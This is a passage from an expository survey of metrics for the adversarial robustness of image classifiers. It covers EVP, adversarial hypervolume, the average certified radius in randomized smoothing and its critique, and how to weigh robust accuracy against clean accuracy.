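The formula is derived from a classifier's expected usefulness, which is its accuracy averaged over the attacks it is likely to meet, with any accuracy below τ counted as zero. The average is weighted by p(ε), the probability of meeting an attack of size ε, and EVP assumes all sizes are equally likely. McCoppin and colleagues want users to set τ from the costs of errors in their own application. A machine that sorts post, for example, might save money only if it misreads at most 5% of addresses. The paper's fallback for τ is half a standard deviation above chance, or 25% accuracy for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand.

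McCoppin and colleagues tested EVP on pretrained ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR images, using ℓ2 attacks and τ = 70%. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.5 gave a higher EVP than training at larger budgets. The larger budgets improved accuracy only against strong attacks, where it was already below 70%, and lowered it against weaker attacks, where it was still high enough to count toward EVP. They note that the same trade-off would raise a score like ARA.

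The best network also depended on τ. The naturally trained network scored best when τ was above about 95%, and the one trained at a budget of 0.25 scored best between 85% and 95%. As τ fell further, the best-scoring network was one trained against increasingly large perturbations.

A hard threshold makes the score jump when accuracy crosses it. The ResNet-44 of Woods and colleagues has 68.4% clean accuracy, just below the threshold of τ = 70%, so its EVP is zero, even though its ARA is well above that of the more accurate network. McCoppin and colleagues suggest softer thresholds as future work.

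The computation EVP needs depends mainly on the number of budgets, since McCoppin and colleagues ran PGD separately at each one. They recommend spacing ℓ2 budgets 0.1 or less apart. Their main experiment used a spacing of 0.25, which is too coarse for a naturally trained network because its accuracy falls below 70% before the first nonzero budget. The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, then gives half of 95 × 0.25, or about 12 (with accuracy in per cent). With a spacing of 0.01, they obtained 6.5.

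### Using confidence as well as correctness

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, wanted a score that could separate networks with similar robust accuracy. Their adversarial hypervolume uses the margin, which is the probability a network gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. For each image x with label y, the attack looks for the perturbation within budget z that makes the margin smallest, and a negative margin counts as zero:

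$$F(z) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le z}\; \max\Big(0,\; p_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i\ne y} p_i(x+\delta)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{AH} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} F(z)\,dz$$

The published score is the average of AH over the test images. Guo and colleagues approximated the integral by running a 20-step attack at each of ten evenly spaced budgets, which takes 200 steps per image. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of budgets, and they found it negligible beyond ten. The user chooses the maximum budget, the norm and the measure of confidence.

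Their main comparison covers robust CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench collection and a ResNet-18 that they trained with gradually increasing budgets. These are some of the results for ℓ∞ attacks up to 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Adversarial hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, natural training | 94.78% | 0% | 0.0611 |
| ResNet-18, Guo and colleagues | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.4622 |
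| ResNet-18, best robust accuracy of its size | 86.86% | 57.71% | 0.3641 |
| WideResNet-34-10, highest hypervolume | 86.68% | 61.77% | 0.4993 |
| WideResNet-28-10, best robust accuracy | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.4286 |

The WideResNet-28-10 in the last row beats the ResNet-18 of Guo and colleagues by 2.3 points of clean accuracy and 17.7 points of robust accuracy, yet it has a lower hypervolume, probably because it assigns less confidence to its correct answers. When Guo and colleagues trained their network without generated images, its robust accuracy fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but its hypervolume rose from 0.4622 to 0.5626. They attribute this to overconfidence and recommend reporting both measures.

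Anyone can raise the score without changing any predictions. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a margin of 0.20. Multiplying its class scores by five changes the probabilities to about 0.88 and 0.12, and the margin to 0.77. As the multiplier grows, every positive margin approaches 1, and the hypervolume approaches the average of accuracy over the budgets. Differences in hypervolume therefore reflect both robustness and how each network scales its confidence.

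### One pair of networks, several scores

Hou and Liu's own method, the Threat Conditional Network or TCN, takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to suit. During training, it sees unaltered images and images attacked at four budgets. A setting called M controls the share of unaltered images, which is 20% when M is 1 and 50% when M is 4. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the two settings gave these accuracies:

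| Setting | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 73.31% | 62.73% | 53.81% | 38.79% | 21.81% |
| M = 4 | 76.52% | 61.85% | 51.28% | 37.71% | 21.14% |

With the trapezoid rule and budgets counted in steps of 1/255, the area for M = 1 is

$$\frac{73.31+62.73}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{62.73+53.81}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{53.81+38.79}{2}\cdot 2 + \frac{38.79+21.81}{2}\cdot 4 = 340.1$$

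The same sum for M = 4 is 332.4. For the scores with a threshold, straight lines between the tested budgets give the point where accuracy drops too low:

| Score | M = 1 | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole area up to 8/255 | **340.1** | 332.4 |
| EVP, τ = 50% | **152.6** | 135.3 |
| EVP, τ = 70% | 22.4 | **32.6** |
| ROBY, Θ = 50% | **31.3%** | 27.4% |
| ROBY, Θ = 70% | 3.9% | **5.6%** |

M = 1 is more accurate at every attacked budget, so it does better on the whole area and at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 70%, M = 4 does better on both scores. Accuracy then counts only up to 0.31/255 for M = 1 and 0.44/255 for M = 4, so the result depends almost entirely on clean accuracy and on the assumption that accuracy falls in a straight line from 0 to 1/255. A reliable comparison at this threshold would need several tests below 1/255. ARA would need attacks stronger than 8/255, because at 8/255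 both settings are still far above the 1% accuracy of guessing.

Hou and Liu gave the network the budget as an input before each attack, so these rows are not quite the curves of two fixed classifiers. An adversary would not reveal the budget, and when Hou and Liu fixed that input at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.85% to 87.44%.

### Hidden weights on clean accuracy

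Hou and Liu rank methods by the plain average of accuracy at their five budgets, which gives clean accuracy a weight of 20%. The trapezoid rule uses the same five numbers but weights each by how much of the range it covers:

| Score | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Area up to 8/255 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% | 37.5% | 25% |

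Three of the five tests are at 2/255 or below, so the plain average puts 60% of its weight on the weakest quarter of the range. Adding more tests near zero would raise that share. The area doesn't have this problem, but its weight on clean accuracy shrinks as the tests get closer together. That weight is only 0.6% with eighty equal steps and zero in an exact integral, where clean accuracy matters only because accuracy under very weak attacks is close to it. ARC adds up accuracies at eleven strengths, so clean accuracy gets one eleventh of the weight. Adversarial hypervolume leaves out the unaltered image.

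The maximum budget has an even larger effect. These are the average heights of the curves for the three networks at the start of this section, again by the trapezoid rule except in the last row:

| Budgets included | Trained at 1/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/255 | **85.9%** | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| 0 to 4/255 | 74.9% | **77.9%** | 75.4% |
| 0 to 8/255 | 55.3% | 64.5% | **64.9%** |
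| Plain average of the five tests | 65.6% | **70.6%** | 69.8% |

Each network wins for some choice of range. Extending the range adds weight to strong attacks, which favours networks trained against them.

The weights can also determine whether a new method seems to work. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, TCN with a ResNet-18 has a plain average of 66.4%, compared with 65.2% for ordinary adversarial training at 4/255. When the score is the area up to 8/255, adversarial training is slightly ahead, with 57.2% against 57.1%. TCN is more accurate on clean images and against the weakest attack, but less accurate at 2/255 and above.

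Scionis and colleagues try to avoid choosing a budget. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a defence's curve by the area for a hypothetical ideal defence, which matches the pool's most resistant defence on each image. Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the ideal defence's accuracy reaches zero. Every other defence has reached zero by then, so the area under its curve is its average distance to misclassification, and the DOI ranks defences by that average. Adding a defence to the pool can change every DOI but not the order of the existing defences.

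The ranking therefore doesn't require choosing a maximum budget, but it still gives equal weight to equal ranges of budget, including those far above 8/255. C6, a CIFAR-10 network in the pool, has the highest DOI for ℓ∞ attacks, at 87.7%, compared with 83.8% for the runner-up. At 8/255, however, C6 ranks third with 66.7% robust accuracy, while the DOI runner-up has 67.9%.

To calculate the DOI, Scionis and colleagues run a set of minimum-distance attacks on 1,000 images, using up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. AutoAttack needed up to about 7,600 for a single perturbation size. Most DOI values barely changed between the 4,000-pass and 12,000-pass tests, so the shorter test can often rule out a weak defence. If a defence's curve from the shorter test is already below a rival's curve from the 12,000-pass test, running the longer test on that defence cannot put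 it ahead. A stronger attack from outside the set still could, by lowering the rival's curve.

The norm remains a free choice too. C6 ranks first of 20 for ℓ∞ attacks but 16th for ℓ2 attacks.

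## What happens when researchers compete on a single combined score?

The hidden weights a combined score gives to accuracy and robustness matter more once researchers design training methods to raise that score. The best-documented case is the average certified radius (ACR), a standard measure of progress for a defence called randomized smoothing. Most of the methods that raised ACR sacrificed some clean accuracy, and in 2025 critics of the measure set a record ACR on CIFAR-10 by discarding training images that were hard for their network to classify.

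### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by making many copies of it and adding different random noise to each. An ordinary "base" classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, far longer than the attacks the method protects against. The base classifier has to be trained on noisy images, or it would fail on the copies.

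Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above ½, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and R is the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13 when p_A is 0.6, 0.64 when it is 0.9 and 1.16 when it is 0.99.

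The proof looks for the base classifier that would make an attack easiest. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The shift does most damage if the base classifier changes its answer at a flat boundary at right angles to it. Since a share p_A of the cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. After the shift, the share on the near side is

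$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above ½ as long as δ is shorter than R. Every other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any network.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p_A, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound isn't above ½, the method abstains. Even if all N copies get the same label, the bound is only α^(1/N), where α is the allowed chance of error, so with the usual settings no image can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

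More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and this classifier had 67% clean accuracy. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

### From many radii to one number

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Plotting it against r gives a curve, and two such curves often cross. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, pointed out that this makes classifiers hard to compare unless one is better at every radius, so they also reported the average:

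$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CR}(x_i, y_i)$$

The average certified radius (ACR) combines accuracy and robustness because an image's certified radius counts as zero if the classifier gets the image wrong. ACR equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve.

The paper's training method, also called MACER, increases certified radii directly. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, it certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 67% for SmoothAdv, an earlier method that uses adversarial training. At a radius of 0.75, MACER certified 43% and SmoothAdv 47%, but MACER still had the higher ACR, 0.556 to 0.538.

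### Rankings that depend on the number of samples

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using ACR for this purpose. They begin by proving that a constant classifier can reach any ACR, however high, given enough noisy copies. With K classes, the constant classifier that always predicts the most common one is right on at least 1/K of the images. Noise never changes its answer, so on those images it gets the largest radius that N copies can certify:

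$$\mathrm{ACR} \ge \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big)$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases, but extremely slowly. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, it is only 0.19, whereas plain training on noisy images gives an ACR of 0.562. The constant classifier would need about 4 × 10⁵² copies of each image to reach 0.76, the record at that noise level. With ten classes, the flaw that the theorem reveals in the definition therefore poses no practical danger.

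With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is right on half of a balanced dataset, with one that labels every image correctly and has a p_A of 0.9 on each. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, their ACRs are:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Always correct, p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
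| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice because more copies help the two classifiers in different ways. The accurate classifier's radius rises towards a limit of Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius keeps growing on the half it gets right. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. At the standard 100,000 copies, it scores about 1.9 and the accurate classifier about 1.3.

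Most papers use the same number of copies, so this seldom distorts published comparisons directly. It matters more to a user who has enough compute for only 100 copies per image but relies on a ranking made with 100,000.

### The weight on easy images

ACR also depends much more on images the classifier already handles well. Suppose σ is 1 and p_A, the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of an image, rises from 0.99 to 0.999. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius grows from about 2.3 to 3.0. On an image where the base classifier was always wrong, p_A would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 to add the same 0.7, which would also make the vote correct.

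The cause is the slope of the radius formula:

$$\frac{dR}{dp_A} = \frac{\sigma}{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big)}$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The slope is about 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999. Below 0.5 the radius is zero, so raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.45 adds nothing.

Zhai and colleagues had already found that the steep slope made gradients explode during training. They solved this by no longer rewarding an image once its radius passed a fixed limit. They chose 4σ, just above the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, so training could still gain from the easiest images.

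The cut-off at ½ comes partly from a simplification. The full formula of Cohen and colleagues also uses the probability p_B of the second most common label:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

An image with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20 then has a radius of 0.36σ instead of zero. Most researchers replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, to avoid estimating several probabilities at once. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) estimate them less wastefully by grouping unlikely classes together. Estimating p_B gives some harder images a nonzero radius but leaves the steep slope near 1 unchanged.

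### What the leading methods gave up

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods, published at four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, to find out how much the field relied on ACR. Ten customised the base model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven of those based their claim on it even though their methods did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius.

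They also tested the main methods on CIFAR-10. These are the results for the smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5:

| Training method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.75 | Gradient ratio, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 4.8% | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 12.9% | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 16.0% | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 20.5% | 0.99 |
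| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 20.6% | 4.28 |

Every method with a higher ACR than plain noise training has lower clean accuracy. Each leaves more images with a p_A below ½ than plain noise training does, and its extra ACR comes from images whose p_A is already high.

The gradient ratio compares how strongly easy images (p_A above ½) and hard ones (below ½) affect the network's weights during training. Under plain noise training, a hard image affects them about twice as strongly as an easy one, because the network makes more mistakes on it. Under CAT-RS, which uses different losses for easy and hard images, an easy image has more than four times the effect of a hard one. The accuracy figures are better evidence of the pattern, because the ratio doesn't rise steadily with ACR. Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio.

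These results don't show that ACR caused researchers to trade clean accuracy for larger radii. SmoothAdv already made that trade in 2019, a year before Zhai and colleagues first evaluated classifiers with ACR. A more cautious reading is that ACR rewarded the trade and made the loss of clean accuracy easy to overlook.

### A record ACR without the hard images

If ACR mainly rewards progress on easy images, a method that concentrates on them openly should also score well. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to plain noise training on CIFAR-10:

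1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the training data, they permanently removed every image with a p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level.
2. They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius was larger.
3. They replaced random noise that the network could handle with noise of the same length that an attack had adjusted to cause a mistake. This gave the network something to learn even from very easy images.

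The result was the highest ACR at all three noise levels:

| σ | Training images kept | Plain noise training (clean / ACR) | CAT-RS (clean / ACR) | Hard images discarded (clean / ACR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 81.3% / 0.486 | 76.3% / 0.562 | 76.6% / **0.564** |
| 0.5 | 80% | 68.7% / 0.562 | 62.3% / 0.757 | 59.3% / **0.760** |
| 1.0 | 58% | 51.5% / 0.534 | 43.2% / 0.815 | 42.0% / **0.844** |

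The new method clearly sets a record only at σ = 1. Over three training runs, its ACR averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5, slightly above. Small differences in ACR are unreliable. For example, MACER scored higher than SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25 in its original paper, but scored lower (0.529 against 0.544) when Sun and colleagues compared them. On ImageNet, where they left out the second change, their method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best existing method's gain over plain noise training.

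The table also shows that the new method's ACR is highest at σ = 1. Someone who chose the noise level by ACR would therefore use a smoothed classifier that fails to label 58% of unaltered images correctly.

Discarding images accounted for little of the accuracy lost at low noise. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.2%. The network was already getting most of the discarded images wrong. Adjusting the noise alone raised ACR to 0.537 but cut clean accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1, however, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

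Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. At σ = 0.5, their own method certifies 23.0% of images at a radius of 1.75, nearly five times as many as plain noise training does. The method is an improvement for users who need protection against attacks of that size. They give face recognition as an example where it would fail the user, because a system could have a high ACR without ever learning to recognise certain people.

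### Weighting images by difficulty

Five years earlier, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, had criticised the average radius for a different reason. Some images lie close to the true boundary between classes, so even an ideal classifier would have a small radius there. The average therefore depends on how many easy and hard images the test set happens to contain. They proposed dividing each radius r by a measure of how easy the classifier finds the image:

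$$R_\nu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i,y_i)}{g(\ell_i)}, \qquad g(\ell) = -\ln\big(e^{\ell}-1\big)$$

Here ℓ is the standard classification loss, and g(ℓ) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. For a two-class logistic regression with weights β, the radius is exactly the log-odds divided by ‖β‖. If ‖β‖ is 2, an image with p = 0.9 has a radius of 1.10 and one with p = 0.6 has a radius of 0.20, but both contribute 0.5 to the score. For this model, the score is accuracy divided by ‖β‖, so it does not depend on how far the correctly labelled images lie from the boundary.

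Giraudon and colleagues checked this on neural networks by splitting 100 test images into an easier and a harder half. They measured the difference between the two halves' scores divided by their sum, which was 0.38 on MNIST and 0.44 on CIFAR-10 for the average radius, but 0.08 and 0.12 for the weighted score. The samples were small, and they estimated the radii by trying random directions, which usually miss the nearest harmful perturbation.

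The weighted score, like adversarial hypervolume, depends on how a classifier scales its confidence, so doubling all the weights of a logistic regression halves the score without changing any radius. With more than two classes, a network can also label an image correctly while giving the right class a probability of only 0.4. The log-odds are then negative, so a larger radius on that image lowers the score.

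### Reporting the distribution instead

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting a curve rather than another single number. If everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same α, the curve should show the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. If those settings vary, it should show the distribution of p_A, meaning the share of test images whose p_A is at least p, for every p from 0.5 to 1. Here p_A must be the probability of the *correct* label, because a constant classifier gives the same label a probability of 1 on every image.

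A user can convert this distribution into certified accuracy for any number of copies without running the network again. For example, suppose σ is 1 and the user can use only 100 copies, with α = 0.01. Certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires a p_A of at least 0.81. The record-setting method reaches that level on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% under the standard settings.

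Under their rule, one classifier is better than another only if its share is higher at every p. CAT-RS beats SmoothMix this way at σ = 0.5, but many other pairs have no winner, and the record-setting method is the worst of those tested at σ = 0.5 when p is below 0.75. For a fixed noise level and number of copies, the distribution is the certified-accuracy curve with a different horizontal axis, so two classifiers' distributions cross as often as their certified-accuracy curves do. Zhai and colleagues introduced ACR to get around this difficulty. Users can see the choice between easy and hard images in the distribution, but they still have to make it.

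### ACR since the critique

Researchers still use ACR. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) claims the best results to date in both certified accuracy and ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calculates how much ACR falls when the user takes fewer samples, by integrating the radius over the distribution of p_A. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and lists the lack of clear criteria for judging certification methods among the field's main gaps.

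Other recent work compares methods radius by radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) follow up on the critique by trying to improve certified accuracy at small and large radii together. One smoothed network chooses a noise level for each image, and another classifies the image at that level. The guarantee covers only the radius within which both the chosen level and the label are certain to stay the same. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods of this kind, and it took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than competing methods at every radius and noise level in its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparison, the kind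 of uniform improvement that Sun and colleagues asked for.

Reporting every radius doesn't remove the incentive to concentrate on easy images. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) highlights improvements of up to 182.6% over the best earlier method at large radii, but the new method does worse at some small radii on MNIST and ImageNet. Relative gains look most impressive at large radii because earlier methods certify few images there.

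## How should the weight on robustness be chosen?

The weight on robust accuracy in a weighted mean determines how much clean accuracy is worth giving up for robustness, a decision users could make themselves from a full curve. Most papers set this weight without much justification. One way to choose it is to estimate how often an adversary will attack.

### The weight as a share of attacked inputs

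*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) defines the weight in Weighted Robust Accuracy as π, the probability that an input is adversarial. If a classifier has clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r, the score (1 − π)a + πr is its expected accuracy. Suppose a is 85%, r is 50% and an adversary attacks 100 of every 1,000 inputs. The classifier correctly classifies 765 of the 900 ordinary inputs and 50 of the 100 attacked ones, so its expected accuracy is 81.5%.

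On this reading, the equal weights that Zhao and colleagues use are right for a system in which half of all inputs are attacks. The only reason they give for weighting the two equally is that accuracy and robustness are equally important.

The other combined scores also imply an attacked share. For small changes in accuracy, a score with an exchange rate of e behaves like a weighted mean with π = e/(1 + e). For a classifier with 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy, the implied share is 63% for the product of the two accuracies, 74% for NRR and 92% for F-beta with β = 2. Li and colleagues chose β = 0.5 to favour clean accuracy, but the exchange rate for their own method is still 1.09, which implies a share of 52%.

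### The break-even share

Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by Δa and raises robust accuracy by Δr. The defended and undefended classifiers have the same expected accuracy when (1 − π)Δa = πΔr, which gives a break-even share of

$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + \Delta r}$$

If the attacked share is below this threshold, the undefended classifier gets more inputs right. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule.

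An undefended CIFAR-10 network has 95.29% clean accuracy, and the main TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD. If the undefended network's robust accuracy is 0%, as it was for Zhao and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks under PGD and AutoAttack, the break-even share is 10.37/(10.37 + 56.61), or about 15.5%, where 10.37 is the difference in clean accuracy.

A more recent pair has a break-even share of about 7.3%. It consists of the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, with 99.5% clean accuracy, and a 2024 robust model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. Better defences don't account for the whole difference in break-even share, because the pairs also differ in architecture and attack. For instance, the TRADES network's share would be 16.3% if calculated from its AutoAttack result of 53.08%.

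The same calculation for the most robust model in each track of VanillaBench gives these break-even shares, again assuming that undefended models have no robust accuracy:

| Track | Most robust model (clean / robust) | Against the best undefended model | Against the median undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
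| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 16.4% | 5.8% |

On ImageNet, the break-even share depends heavily on which undefended model the user would otherwise deploy.

The formula also explains why Zhao and colleagues' undefended network had a higher equal-weight mean than their TRADES network on Tiny ImageNet. The break-even share for that pair is 59%, above the 50% implied by equal weights.

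A user can compare two robust networks in the same way. In the TRADES sweep on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the combined score if more than 13.5% of inputs are attacks. Raising it from 4 to 5 does so only if more than about 75% are.

### When attackers choose whether to attack

The formula treats π as fixed, but attackers respond to costs and rewards. Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender picks a classifier while the adversary decides whether to attack. The adversary controls at most a share r_max of the inputs. Each attack costs O, a success earns R₊ and a failure costs a further R₋. Attacking pays if the success rate is above

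$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

If an attack costs 1, a success earns 10 and a failure costs a further 2, this threshold is 25%. Attacking the TRADES network is therefore profitable, because 43% of attacks on it succeed, while attacking the 2024 robust model is slightly unprofitable, with a success rate of 24.7%.

A robust classifier can therefore be worth more than the break-even formula implies. If attackers can see which classifier is in use and don't attack the robust one, its accuracy stays at 93.6%. The undefended model's expected accuracy falls below that once r_max exceeds 5.9%, compared with a break-even of 7.3% when attackers don't respond to the choice of classifier.

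In Samsinger and colleagues' game, the defender and the adversary choose at the same time. If the adversary gains from attacking the undefended classifier but not the robust one, and r_max is above the break-even share, the only equilibrium is for both sides to randomise. The adversary then attacks exactly the break-even share of inputs, which leaves the defender indifferent between the classifiers. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because a small change by either side gives the other a reason to stop randomising.

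They expect attacks to require few resources and failed attacks to go unpunished, so that μ is close to zero and adversaries attack every input they control. The share of inputs attacked is then r_max, which they suggest could realistically be as low as 1%. At that level, a defender who only wants to maximise expected accuracy would use the undefended classifier in every comparison above. But they acknowledge that neither side knows r_max in practice.

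Attacks can also come in bursts, which don't show up in the average share of inputs that are attacked. If 1% of a year's inputs are attacks, an adversary might have attacked every input for three or four days and none for the rest of the year. An undefended classifier would have the higher average accuracy over the year but be useless on those days. A user who needs the system to work every day should give robustness more weight than the average share suggests.

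### Errors that differ in cost

Samsinger and colleagues assume that mistakes on ordinary and attacked inputs cost the same, and leave unequal costs to future work. Adding them is straightforward. If an ordinary error costs c_n and an error under attack costs c_a, the expected cost per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,c_n\,(1-a) + \pi\,c_a\,(1-r)$$

with the accuracies written as fractions. Setting the costs of the two classifiers equal and writing k for c_a/c_n gives

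$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a + k\,\Delta r}$$

If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls from 15.5% to 1.8% for the TRADES pair and from 7.3% to 0.8% for the newer pair. The ratio k can also be below 1, as in spam filtering, where letting an advertisement through does less harm than deleting a genuine message. If k is 0.1, the break-even share for the newer pair rises to 44%.

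The weight that robust accuracy should get in a weighted mean is then

$$w = \frac{\pi k}{1-\pi+\pi k}$$

When 1% of inputs are under attack, equal weights are right only if an error under attack does 99 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That ratio may be reasonable for a system that controls access to a building, but a paper's use of equal weights for CIFAR-10 doesn't justify it.

Costs can also depend on which mistake the adversary causes. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a matrix with one cost for each pair of true and predicted classes. For a malware detector, labelling a malicious file as safe would have a high cost, while the opposite mistake could have zero cost if no attacker would want to cause it. The paper's robust cost is the total cost of the adversarial examples divided by the number of test inputs for which some mistake has a cost. An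 input adds more to the total if an adversary could push it into several costly classes.

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same kind of matrix to randomized smoothing, to prevent serious mistakes while keeping overall accuracy similar. A detector trained this way could be the best choice for its user even if its robust accuracy is unimpressive, because robust accuracy counts every mistake equally.

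### Attacks that ignore the budget

The break-even formula also assumes that real attackers use the same type of attack as the test. Gürel and colleagues point out that robustness to one type of attack usually doesn't carry over to others. They study road signs, where attackers can alter the sign itself and have no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

An attack outside the budget can reduce the benefit of a defence without reducing the loss of clean accuracy. Suppose real attacks cut the 2024 robust model to 20% accuracy and the undefended one to zero. The break-even share then rises from 7.3% to 22.8%. If both models fall to zero, the robust one is never worth its loss of clean accuracy. Weaker attacks may leave the undefended model with some accuracy, which also makes Δr smaller if the robust model's accuracy rises by less than the undefended model's.

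*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example where those rules apply. That example would also help set the weight on robustness, because it would show who attacks, which inputs they control and what they gain.

### Training between the average and the worst case

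Some researchers build the compromise into training. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) requires a classifier to withstand most perturbations within the budget instead of all. A tolerance ρ sets the maximum share of perturbations that may cause a mistake. With ρ at 1%, an image that the classifier gets wrong under 0.5% of random perturbations counts as a success, but it would fail a worst-case test.

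Earlier methods replaced the worst-case loss with softer summaries of the losses over many perturbations. Robey and colleagues object that the settings of those methods have no clear relation to robustness, whereas ρ has a direct meaning. They prove that in some high-dimensional problems, achieving their kind of robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every alternative they tested by six points when classifiers had to withstand 99% of perturbations.

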